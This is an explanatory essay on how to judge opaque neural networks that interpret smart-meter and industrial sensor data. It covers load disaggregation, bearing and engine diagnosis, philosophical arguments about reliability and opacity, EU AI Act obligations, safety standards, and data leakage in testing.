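# Judging neural networks that read industrial and smart-meter sensors when their working cannot be traced

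## How a network turns sensor readings into an answer nobody can trace

Electricity suppliers, factories and airlines keep long records of sensor readings, and engineers increasingly use neural networks to interpret them. A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. The network takes in a stretch of readings and gives an answer, such as that a dishwasher ran this afternoon or that an engine has about forty flights left. The answers are often right, but people cannot follow the steps that led to any of them, even with full access to the weights. This is called opacity, and it prevents people who rely on the answers from checking them in the ordinary way, by going through the working.

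The easiest example is a household electricity meter, which records the total power the house draws over time, called the aggregate signal. A supplier might want a network to work out from this signal whether the kettle or the dishwasher ran. Researchers call this task non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM), because nobody has to enter the home to fit a sensor to each appliance. Suppliers can use the results to itemise bills or to find customers who could move some demand away from peak hours. *Towards trustworthy Energy Disaggregation* (Kaselimi, Protopapadakis and colleagues, 2022) adds that the results can help find faults. For example, a fridge with a damaged seal goes through its frosting cycle more often than a sound one, which shows up in its electricity use.

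### One total, many appliances

Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025), in *Few Labels are all you need*, write the problem as a sum:

x(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + aₙ(t) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the meter reading at time t, each a(t) is the power of one of the n appliances in the house, and ε(t) is noise, mainly measurement error. The left side is one known number and the right side has many unknown ones, so the equation alone cannot determine how much power each appliance is using. A reading of 2,300 watts could come from a 2,000-watt kettle plus a fridge and some lights, or from a dishwasher heating its water with the same fridge and lights on. *Sequence-to-point learning with neural networks for non-intrusive load monitoring* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) calls the problem unidentifiable for this reason. The shape of the signal over time distinguishes the two cases. A kettle draws steady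 power for a few minutes and stops, while a dishwasher heats in bursts over a programme of an hour or more.

A supplier might want to know whether an appliance ran at all in a window of time, which is called detection, or at which moments it ran, which is called localisation. To train or test a network on either task, researchers need the true answer, which usually comes from a submeter, a sensor on one appliance. Somebody must also set the power level at which the appliance counts as on. Petralia and colleagues put it at 500 watts for a kettle and 300 for a dishwasher, while Zhang and colleagues list 2,000 watts for a kettle and 10 for a dishwasher. A dishwasher that draws 50 watts between two heating phases is therefore off by the first convention and on by the second, and part of what looks like error in a network may come from this choice.

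### A method that a person could check by hand

George Hart, an electrical engineer who began this work at MIT in the 1980s, solved a good part of the problem without a neural network. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* describes his method, which looks for sudden steps in the total. A particular refrigerator might draw 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 units of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and the motor without doing any work. A jump in the total by both amounts means the refrigerator has come on, and a matching drop means it has gone off.

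The monitor needs no advance list of the appliances in the house. In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, Hart describes how the software first collects many steps in power and groups those of similar size. The groups form what Hart calls a "code table" for reading later steps. Timing then helps to identify the appliance behind each group. For example, a burner on an electric stove switches fully on and off every few seconds, whereas an oven thermostat does so over minutes.

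Each decision this method makes has a short justification, so a person can trace any error to a particular place. If the record shows a step of +250 watts at 14:10 and one of −250 watts at 14:25, the method concludes that the refrigerator ran for 15 minutes and used 62.5 watt-hours. A householder who disputes this can look up the two steps and the entry in the table, and may find that a pump with nearly the same power caused them.

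In early tests on three homes, the prototype detected 75 to 90 percent of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. It also revealed a failed septic pump that the owner did not know about. Hart says the method cannot handle appliances that use little power, vary their power continuously or never switch on or off. Dishwashers and washing machines, which have several components and power levels, needed further research. Hart later modelled them as a set of states, such as fill, rinse and spin, with rules for moving between them.

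### Why deep learning took over

A washing machine leaves a detailed pattern in a home's total power reading. The motor's rapid switching makes the power swing by about 200 watts, and the drum produces ramps in power as it speeds up towards the end. Kelly and Knottenbelt (2015), in *Neural NILM*, note that people can learn to spot such patterns by eye, but that writing a detector for each one takes a long time and the detectors may fail on noisy data. Image recognition had the same problem until 2012, when a deep neural network, one with many layers of calculation, built its own detectors from raw pictures. It cut the error in a well-known contest to 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Kelly and Knottenbelt tried the same approach on meter data, training a separate network for each appliance, with between 1 million and 150 million weights in each. On average, their networks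 beat both of the older algorithms they tested for comparison.

How much this move improves accuracy is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) trained both kinds of model on data from some British houses and tested them on others. Ombiro scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. A convolutional network (the type described below) scored 0.450, or 0.496 after some calibration, against 0.447 for older methods such as decision trees. The network was small and Ombiro did not tune it, so a better one might well score higher, but the opaque model is not necessarily the more accurate one.

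Training needs many hours of submeter data, and two public British datasets supply much of it. Kelly and Knottenbelt recorded the first, which they describe in *The UK-DALE dataset, domestic appliance-level electricity demand and whole-house demand* (2014). It covers five homes, with a reading from each monitored appliance every six seconds. One home has 655 days of data on 54 channels, and the others have several months each. Murray, Stankovic and Stankovic describe the second, REFIT, in *An electrical load measurements dataset of United Kingdom households* (2017). They recorded the total electrical load and nine appliances in each of 20 houses every eight seconds for two years, capturing more than 250,000 appliance uses. Both datasets cover long periods but very few households. Liu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in Smart Grids*, count UK-DALE among the three most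 used datasets of its kind and remark on how few homes the three contain.

Ordinary meters also record far less detail. Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) note in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* that most installations store one reading every 10 to 60 minutes. At half-hour spacing, a dishwasher and a washing machine look much alike, and a kettle that boils for three minutes is hardly visible in the average. A result on six-second data is therefore weak evidence of what a supplier can do with the meters it already has.

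### One window passes through a network

Petralia and colleagues' CamAL system uses five small convolutional networks to detect one appliance. Each takes a window of 510 meter readings as input, which would cover eight and a half hours at one reading a minute. The software first divides every reading by 1,000, so 2,000 watts becomes 2.0.

The network then slides filters along the window. A filter is a short row of weights, say five. At each position, the computer multiplies the five weights by the five readings beneath them and adds up the products. A made-up filter might have the weights −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 (real ones are untidy decimals). The sum is zero over a flat stretch of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. It is 4.0 over 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2.2, 2.2, where a kettle has just come on. It is −4.0 where the kettle goes off again, and a later operation turns negative values into zero. This filter therefore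 picks out moments when the power jumps up.

As the filter moves along the window, it produces a row of sums, roughly one for each moment, called a feature map. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps. A patient person could still trace these maps, because each is calculated directly from the meter readings. The second layer's filters slide along all 64 maps together, so each new number combines numbers from all 64. The network has nine such layers, in three blocks of three, and each of the two later blocks ends with 128 maps. Each block also adds its own input to its output, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train.

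After the last layer, the network averages each map over the whole window, which leaves 128 numbers. The output step multiplies each number by another weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the dishwasher ran. CamAL averages the probabilities from its five networks and, in its usual setting, counts the dishwasher as detected if the average is above 0.5.

### How training sets the weights

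Engineers choose the number of layers, the width of the filters and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the weights. These start at random values. The computer runs a batch of windows through the network and compares the outputs with the true answers. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this on batch after batch, many thousands of times. The resulting filters are whatever reduced the error on those examples.

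For each appliance, Petralia and colleagues trained fifteen networks, three at each of five filter widths, and kept the five with the lowest error on separate data. Neither the training nor the selection required anyone to know what a filter responds to.

The training examples matter as much as the training procedure. A house's total reading is the sum of its appliances' readings, so Kelly and Knottenbelt could make half of their training windows by adding together recorded runs of single appliances at random times. This seemed to help the networks cope with new houses. A harder problem is that most appliances are off nearly all the time. In the REFIT houses, the kettle is on for a median of 0.71 percent of the time and the microwave for 0.27 percent, according to Ombiro. Two of the older-style models in that study never detected the microwave in use and were still 99.6 percent accurate.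 A neural network can fail in the same way unless its training gives extra weight to the rare moments when an appliance is on.

### Estimating power at each moment

A supplier that wants an itemised bill needs watts for every moment, and detection supplies only one answer per window. For this task Zhang and colleagues proposed sequence-to-point learning, which is now a standard method. The network takes a window of 599 readings of the total, about an hour of UK-DALE data, and outputs a single number: the power of one appliance at the middle reading. The window then moves forward by one reading and the network produces the next number. In symbols,

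a(middle) = F(x₁, x₂, …, x₅₉₉) + error

where F is the whole network and training in effect makes the squared error as small as possible. Zeros fill the gaps at the two ends of the record.

Earlier networks had predicted the appliance's power across the entire window, so each moment received many overlapping predictions. Averaging them blurred the sharp edges where an appliance switches on or off. To predict the middle reading, the network can use the 299 readings before it and the 299 after it. Zhang and colleagues also give a short proof that a network optimised for the middle alone can fit the middle at least as well as the same network optimised for the whole window.

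Zhang and colleagues tested their network on a house not used in training. The average error over five appliances fell from 93.5 watts, with an earlier network of Kelly and Knottenbelt's design, to 15.5 watts. Their network had already cut the error to 18.0 watts when it predicted the whole window, so predicting only the midpoint accounted for little of the gain. They credit the deeper design for most of it.

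### Every weight in view and still no explanation

Each of CamAL's networks has about 570,000 weights. The system uses five networks for the dishwasher, or about 2.85 million weights, and another 2.85 million weights for the kettle. The code is public, and anyone who trains the system can print out every weight.

Nearly every weight applies at each of the 510 positions in the window, so a single network performs about 290 million multiplications to produce one probability. A person working from the printout at one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about nine years. They would get the same probability as the computer and still have no reason to give the householder. Each step is easy to understand as arithmetic, but none stands for a recognizable thing, as an entry in Hart's table stands for a refrigerator. A weight of 0.031 in the sixth layer multiplies a number that already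 combines the mixed outputs of earlier layers, and the same weight is used in every window, whether a kettle ran or not. The weight's position carries no meaning either, because an engineer could shuffle the filters in the middle of a block, reorder the weights that depend on them to match, and get exactly the same outputs.

People can still learn something about such a network. Zhang and colleagues took a window of readings in which a kettle ran, altered it by hand, and plotted the last set of feature maps. All the filters responded to the moments of switching on and off, and some also responded to the level of power. The maps no longer indicated a kettle when the researchers halved its power, but they still did when the researchers doubled it. Zhang and colleagues find this reasonable, which is a little odd, since they say a kettle draws 2,000 to 3,000 watts and no normal kitchen appliance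 boils water at 5,000. The experiment covers one appliance, and the researchers judged the coloured plots by eye. It gives a fair idea of what the network is sensitive to, but does not trace how the network got from the readings to a particular number of watts.

People also call models opaque for other reasons, some of which are easy to remedy. A manufacturer may keep a model secret, but a contract or a regulator can force disclosure. The person inspecting an open model may be unable to read code or equations, but training or a hired specialist will help. Neither obstacle applies to an engineer studying CamAL, whose design and code are published and whose mathematics is elementary. CamAL is still opaque in the strict sense, which means only that the computation is too large and has too few labelled parts for anybody to follow. Kaselimi and colleagues understate this when they call the inner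 workings of recent NILM models "less clear". A buyer who negotiates access to a supplier's weights has overcome secrecy and can run tests, but still has no explanation of how the model reaches its answers.

### Bearings, engines and water plants

The same kind of network reads vibration. A rolling bearing with a pit in one of its rings gives a small knock each time a ball passes over the pit, and a sensor on the housing records the knocks. From a short window of this signal, the network classifies the bearing as healthy or as having a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. Maintenance staff use the diagnosis to decide whether to stop the machine and change the bearing. Much of the published work relies on data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. Engineers there cut pits as small as 0.007 inches across into bearings, ran the bearings on a two-horsepower motor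 under several loads, and took 12,000 or 48,000 readings a second. They used only a handful of bearings, which inflates many of the near-perfect scores on this dataset.

For an aircraft engine, the useful answer is the remaining useful life (RUL), the number of operating cycles left before failure. An airline can use it to plan when to take an engine off the wing. An estimate that is too high is much worse than one that is too low. The standard data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates a turbofan engine. Each simulated engine starts with a slightly different degree of wear, develops a fault and runs until it fails. The record holds three operating settings and 21 sensor values for every cycle. The test records stop some time before failure, and the network has to estimate how many cycles remained. The simplest of the dataset's four parts has 100 engines for training and 100 for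 testing. Because the data are simulated, they are plentiful and cleaner than an airline's own.

Engineers usually train plant-alarm networks on normal operation only, because attacks and serious faults are too rare to supply many examples. The network often learns to predict the next readings from the recent ones, and an alarm goes off when the prediction misses by more than a set amount. A common test uses data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains one reading a second from each of 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves), covering seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers staged 36 attacks. In a real plant, the alarm would go to an operator, who must decide whether to shut down a pump or carry on treating water.

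## Deciding how much understanding a use requires

Nobody can trace the outputs of these networks through their weights. How much that matters in a given use depends on who a wrong answer harms, whether anyone notices it and whether anyone can undo it. An electricity supplier might use a network to estimate that a fridge used 40 of the 300 kilowatt-hours on a household's monthly bill. A factory's network might classify a pump bearing as faulty in the outer ring, after which the maintenance software issues a work order. At a water works, the control system might stop a pump without asking anybody when the readings stray too far from the network's prediction.

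An error in the bill's breakdown affects the householder, who will probably never notice it. The fridge has no submeter, which is why the supplier used a network. The main meter still measures the total, so the amount owed is right even when the breakdown is wrong, and the supplier can send a corrected page. The harm comes from acting on the wrong figure. Someone who reads that their fridge uses twice as much electricity as a new model may buy a new one, and a corrected page will not return the money. Errors also matter more if the supplier starts to charge by appliance, for example with a cheaper rate for charging a car, because they then change what people owe.

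The factory itself suffers the consequences of its network's mistakes. If the network flags a sound bearing, the factory loses a few hours and one bearing, and can discover the mistake if somebody inspects the bearing before throwing it away. A missed fault stays hidden until the bearing runs hot or seizes, perhaps damaging the shaft. How bad this is depends on the factory's other precautions. A factory that still inspects its pumps every three months is no worse protected than before, but one that cancelled those inspections because it had bought the network is putting the same network to a far more serious use.

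At the water works, a needless stop is obvious at once, and the operator can restart the pump, though customers may lose pressure in the meantime. A missed failure or attack can affect people who drink the water, and nobody can undo that. The network's command stops the pump before anyone can consider the reasons for it, so an explanation that arrives with the command may help the engineer decide whether to restart but cannot prevent the stop. This use has the most serious errors and the least opportunity to check each answer, so most of the understanding has to come before the network goes into service.

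### The case for going by the record

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on methods nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They justified both with evidence that patients got better. London adds that theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors into giving useless or harmful treatments. On this view, it is a mistake to accept a less accurate model just because somebody can explain it.

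The comparison with licensed drugs is a good one, but it sets a higher standard for a sensor network than its sellers may realise. An aspirin tablet has the same contents in every pharmacy, and regulators license a drug for particular conditions after trials on people who have them. A supplier that retrains its network has in effect changed the drug. The houses change too, as people buy heat pumps and electric cars that were rare when researchers recorded the training data. Evidence like that for a licensed drug would require a fixed version of the network, a stated range of houses and meters, a trial on houses from that range, and somebody to collect reports of failures afterwards. Non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM) was a long way from this in 2022, when Kaselimi and colleagues found that most leading methods had not worked well in houses outside their training data.

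In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give this position a theory of knowledge, which they call computational reliabilism. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine, where a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable. The drinker need not know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. They argue that a researcher may believe the results of a reliable simulation even though nobody could follow all its steps.

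They also add a condition. For Goldman, it is enough that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek want the researcher to have reasons for thinking so, and reasons for trusting the methods that supplied those reasons. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. The reasons can come from four sources:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation, which compares the results with measurements of the real thing;
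- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree;
- the history of successes and failures with the technique;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Durán and Formanek wrote this about simulations, and not all of it applies to a trained network. Programmers can verify a weather simulation against equations that physicists wrote down beforehand, but no such equations exist for a dishwasher detector like CamAL. A reviewer can confirm that its program multiplies and adds as the designers intended, but not that its weights are right for detecting dishwashers. Reviewers must therefore rely mainly on validation. Besides comparing outputs with measurements, somebody must judge whether the result extends to the conditions of the intended use and whether the accuracy there is good enough, which is easy to skip.

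Robustness analysis is more promising, but only if the models really differ. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model had 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. Because the models work so differently, their agreement is a reason to believe the timing. CamAL's five networks also have to agree to some extent before the system reports a dishwasher, but they learned from the same houses and differ mainly in the width of their filters, so they may well share a mistake. It would be more informative to run a step detector like Hart's on the same windows and look at where the two methods disagree.

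### Why opacity might still matter

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the opposing worry its usual name, epistemic opacity. In the definition that Durán and Formanek quote, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no person could know them all. Durán and Formanek divide this knowledge into access to the steps and the ability to survey them, which means checking them in the time a person has. An engineer with CamAL's code, for example, has access to every step but could not survey the steps behind even one answer.

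Familiar parts can make a long process quicker to check. Someone who already understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can count its operation as one step. Hart's step detector consists almost entirely of such parts, while a trained network has very few. Another philosopher, Julian Newman, has argued that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that well-organised programs let people find and correct errors. That may be true of programs that people write, but no programmer wrote a neural network's weights. For these networks, his argument is a reason to choose a different kind of model, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

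Humphreys described the problem without offering a solution. It seems too strong to conclude that nobody is justified in believing the output of an essentially opaque process, since that would rule out most of computational science as well as the dishwasher detector. It is harder to answer the more modest objection that a record of success covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled.

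Someone who knows why a method works can often say in advance where it will stop working. Nobody needs a trial, for example, to predict that Hart's method will miss an appliance whose power varies continuously. Bearings allow a similar prediction. If a bearing has n balls of diameter d, their centres lie on a circle of diameter D, and the shaft turns f times a second, then the balls pass a pit in the fixed outer ring about

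(n/2) × f × (1 − d/D)

times a second. With nine balls, a ratio d/D of 0.2 and 30 turns a second, that makes 108 knocks a second. At 20 turns a second it makes 72. An engineer with this formula knows what to look for at a speed that nobody has tested. A network trained at 30 turns a second may have learned something equivalent to the formula, or it may have learned to respond to 108 knocks a second. Its score at 30 turns a second would be the same in either case.

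The record may also be too short. Suppose a network has met n independent emergencies and missed none. The highest miss rate p that is compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A network that caught all 36 staged attacks in the SWaT data could still have a true miss rate as high as 8 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 2,995. These figures also assume that future attacks will resemble the staged ones, and a real attacker has good reason to make them different.

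Recordings of kettles and dishwashers are plentiful, but the quarter of a million appliance uses in REFIT come from only 20 houses. As evidence about a new house, they are much closer to a sample of 20 than a sample of 250,000.

### The reliabilists' reply

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory from simulations to machine learning. On this account, an algorithm is reliable if it would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Test scores are one sign of reliability. Others are how people built and maintained the software, the standards of the field it comes from, and whether a competent community has examined and accepted the results.

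Durán's main example is a network that nobody should believe despite its scores. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a convolutional network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted criminals from other people. It reached an AUROC of about 95 percent. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here a criminal, elsewhere a faulty machine) above a random negative one, so 50 percent is guessing. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán's verdict is that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of facial traits, however high the score. (Durán also takes the AUROC to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly, which is a different quantity,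 but the argument survives the slip.)

This answers the charge that reliabilists must accept anything with a good score. But the verdict depends on knowing that faces are no guide to criminality, and the implications of such background knowledge differ between sensors. It supports bearing diagnosis, because a pit in a bearing causes knocks that the sensor records. It counts against a network that supposedly finds kettle boils in half-hourly readings, because those readings hardly show them.

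Background knowledge can establish that there is something for a network to find, but not that a particular network found it. A bearing network might have learned the sound of the knocks, or it might have learned to recognise the few individual bearings in its training data. Durán thinks that looking inside a network does little to justify an output, because it is circular to defend the output by citing the same functions that produced it. However, Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanations could use one to find that a network had ignored the scientifically important features. This concession is important because discovering that kind of mistake is the main reason someone deciding whether to rely on a bearing network would want an explanation.

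### What would count as evidence about a meter or a bearing

A reliabilist could accept a meter network after a well-designed trial. The supplier might fit submeters in 100 homes that resemble its customers' homes and whose data was not used in training, then publish the error for each appliance. It would help if an older method gave similar answers and the supplier kept an honest count of complaints. Someone who shares Humphreys's worry could accept the same trial as evidence about those homes and still ask how the network would perform in a home with a heat pump. That person would want something to check in each case, such as the jump in the meter record from which the network inferred a kettle.

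For the bearing network, a reliabilist would want results from machines that were not in its training data, at the speeds and loads of the factory in question, with mechanics opening the bearings afterwards to confirm the diagnosis. The sceptic would want to see the knocks in the vibration record. If an engineer uses the network only to decide where to look, and the record shows a clear peak at 108 knocks a second, the engineer has good grounds to order the repair without trusting the network at all.

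Both sides can accept that last arrangement. Where a person can easily and independently confirm an answer before acting on it, how the network reached it hardly matters. The dispute is serious only where confirmation is difficult, comes too late or never comes. It comes too late for an automatic shutdown. It never comes for the fridge on the bill, though an error there usually does little harm.

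### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act reserves most of its demands for "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property, so a network is not high-risk just because a water company uses it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category "a narrow gateway".

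*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the European Union's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and functions that serve only efficiency, convenience or performance do not count as safety functions. The definition clearly includes an automatic shutdown that protects people and excludes a breakdown of energy use by appliance on a bill.

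Maintenance falls in between, as the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, because the existing safety systems still work independently. High-risk systems include an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. Yet the same page exempts a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, on the grounds that it only enriches the operator's decision. A buyer would probably struggle to distinguish these two grid systems by their design. The classification may change, because the examples accompany draft guidelines, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026)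 likewise invited comments before a final version.

The Commission's page also exempts a system that warns a grid control room of coming outages, partly because a wrong warning does not create an outage. This reasoning is weak because it considers only false alarms. Operators who have come to expect a warning may fail to prevent an outage that the system misses. The pipeline exemption is similarly limited, since it holds only while the other safety systems remain in place. An operator who drops inspections after buying the tool should reconsider whether the exemption still applies.

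For a high-risk system, the Act requires people to understand the output well enough to use it, which takes less understanding than tracing how the system produced it. *Article 13*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. (A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the water company.) Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on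 it too much. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system. An opaque network could plausibly meet all these requirements if its provider documents where it works and fails, so buyers probably can't rely on the Act to make suppliers explain each alarm.

People affected by a decision have a separate right to an explanation, but it does not cover these systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It covers the high-risk systems in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", so a householder who loses water after an automatic shutdown has no right under this article to know why. A householder who doubts the estimate of their fridge's electricity use has no such right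 either, because systems that estimate each appliance's use are not on the high-risk list. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues that consumers must always receive meaningful explanations of automated decisions that affect them individually. The law does not yet require this for electricity bills.

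None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that retrains its network every year may need legal advice on whether that counts as such a change.

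The Omnibus removed factory machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules would cover a network that stops a press to protect the worker beside it, but probably not one that only orders new bearings for the press.

### Safety standards and government guidance

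Engineers who build automatic shutdowns already work to standards of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when needed. The main standard, IEC 61508, grades systems that act only occasionally by how often they fail when called on. The lowest grade requires fewer than one failure in 10, and the next two require fewer than one in 100 and one in 1,000. By the arithmetic above, 36 attacks without a miss would support only the lowest grade. The standard also sets out how engineers should specify, design and review the software. This assumes that somebody can write down what the software should do and check the program against it, but a trained network is specified largely by examples.

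ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives non-binding guidance on this mismatch. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards in full, can apply them with extra measures, or have no adequate methods yet. It also separates AI that takes part in a safety function from AI isolated from it. Its suggested measures include surrounding the AI with conventional functions that keep the machine within safe limits. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

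If a simple pressure switch can stop the pump at the water works regardless of the network's output, and the network can only add stops, then the network can cause a needless stop but can never block a necessary one. If it misses an attack, the plant is no less protected than it was before the network was installed, as long as nobody has removed other protections in the belief that the network replaces them. An opaque network is much easier to justify in this role than as the only safeguard.

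Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and six allied countries give similar voluntary advice in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit, which can lengthen recovery after a failure. They encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but call it "an open question" whether these are adequate for operational technology. A supplier who offers a heatmap as proof of safety therefore claims more than these agencies do.

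Most of the agencies' practical advice would work for a network that nobody can explain. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say operators should set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, keep their manual skills, and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses. They also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because false alarms can outnumber faults even when the network catches most of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bearings develop a fault in a month. A network that catches 9 of them and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the healthy ones will send mechanics about 59 work orders, about 50 of them needless.

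The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a network that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. False alarms should be rare and come with context. The only risk it lists from a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the network misses a failing generator, which is the same omission as in the Commission's outage example. A buyer who copies the template should add that risk and an estimate of what it would cost.

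No law or standard yet sets out how much evidence is needed for each use of a neural network that reads sensors. The levels in the table are a judgement based on the consequences of error described above. The table has separate levels for networks that replace inspections and those that add to them, and for alarms and automatic stops.

| Use | Evidence of reliability needed | Explanation needed |
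|---|---|---|
| Appliance breakdown on a bill, for information | A trial in submetered homes like the customers' own, none of them in the training data, with the error for each appliance | A plain statement of the typical error; no explanation of individual figures |
| Charges that depend on which appliance ran | The same trial, with errors for different types of household, and a way to settle disputes, such as a temporary submeter | For a disputed charge, the stretch of meter data behind it, in a form the customer can check |
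| Work orders in addition to normal inspections | Results on unseen machines of the same type, and the share of orders that mechanics confirm | Enough to show the mechanic where to look |
| Work orders in place of inspections | The same, plus missed faults across the full range of speeds and loads, with enough real faults to put a limit on the miss rate | Tested evidence that the network responds to the fault and not to the individual machine |
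| Alarm to an operator, who decides | False alarms compared with real events, and results under unusual but normal operation | The sensors that departed from the prediction, shown quickly enough to affect the decision |
| Automatic shutdown | Miss and false-stop rates that meet the plant's functional-safety target, and a conventional shutdown that works without the network | Before service, a review of what the network responds to, or a readable model instead; after each stop, a record that helps engineers decide on a restart |

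## Testing the network on houses and machines it has never seen

Nearly every use in the table above calls for results on homes or machines that were not used in training. Published scores often come from an easier test, on the same bearings or houses the network was trained on. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for bearings in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. Some of their networks had a perfect AUROC on bearings from their training data but averaged 63 percent on other bearings, where guessing would score 50 percent.

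### How a network can score perfectly for the wrong reason

Suppose an engineer records a damaged bearing for ten seconds, cuts the recording into one-second pieces, and puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. The test pieces share more than the fault with the training pieces, even though no piece is in both sets. They also share the hum of the motor, the effects of a slightly loose mounting, and anything else that makes this bearing sound different from others. If it is the only bearing in the data with a pit in its outer ring, a network can classify the test pieces correctly by learning either the sound of the pit or the sound of that bearing, so a correct answer doesn't show which it learned.

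Data leakage is a flaw in the split between training and test data that lets a model score well by recognising what it has already seen. Medical researchers cause it when they put samples from one patient in both sets. It is less obvious when an engineer trains a network on recordings of bearings at one motor load and tests it on the same bearings at another. The change of load makes the test harder in one way, but the network can still recognise the bearings.

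Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulation in which they could calculate the best legitimate score. The simulation has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, and describes each sample with 51 numbers. Three of the numbers depend on the fault, averaging 1.5 in a faulty bearing and 0 in a healthy one. Each of the other 48 corresponds to one bearing and averages 8 in samples from that bearing, whether or not it is faulty. All the numbers include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

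A classifier that goes only by the fault can do no better than average the three fault numbers and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, the halfway point. Averaging three numbers reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the halfway point is 1.3 standard deviations from either centre. The chance of landing on the correct side is

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) ≈ 0.9030

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. No model can therefore diagnose new bearings with more than 90.30 percent accuracy, except by luck.

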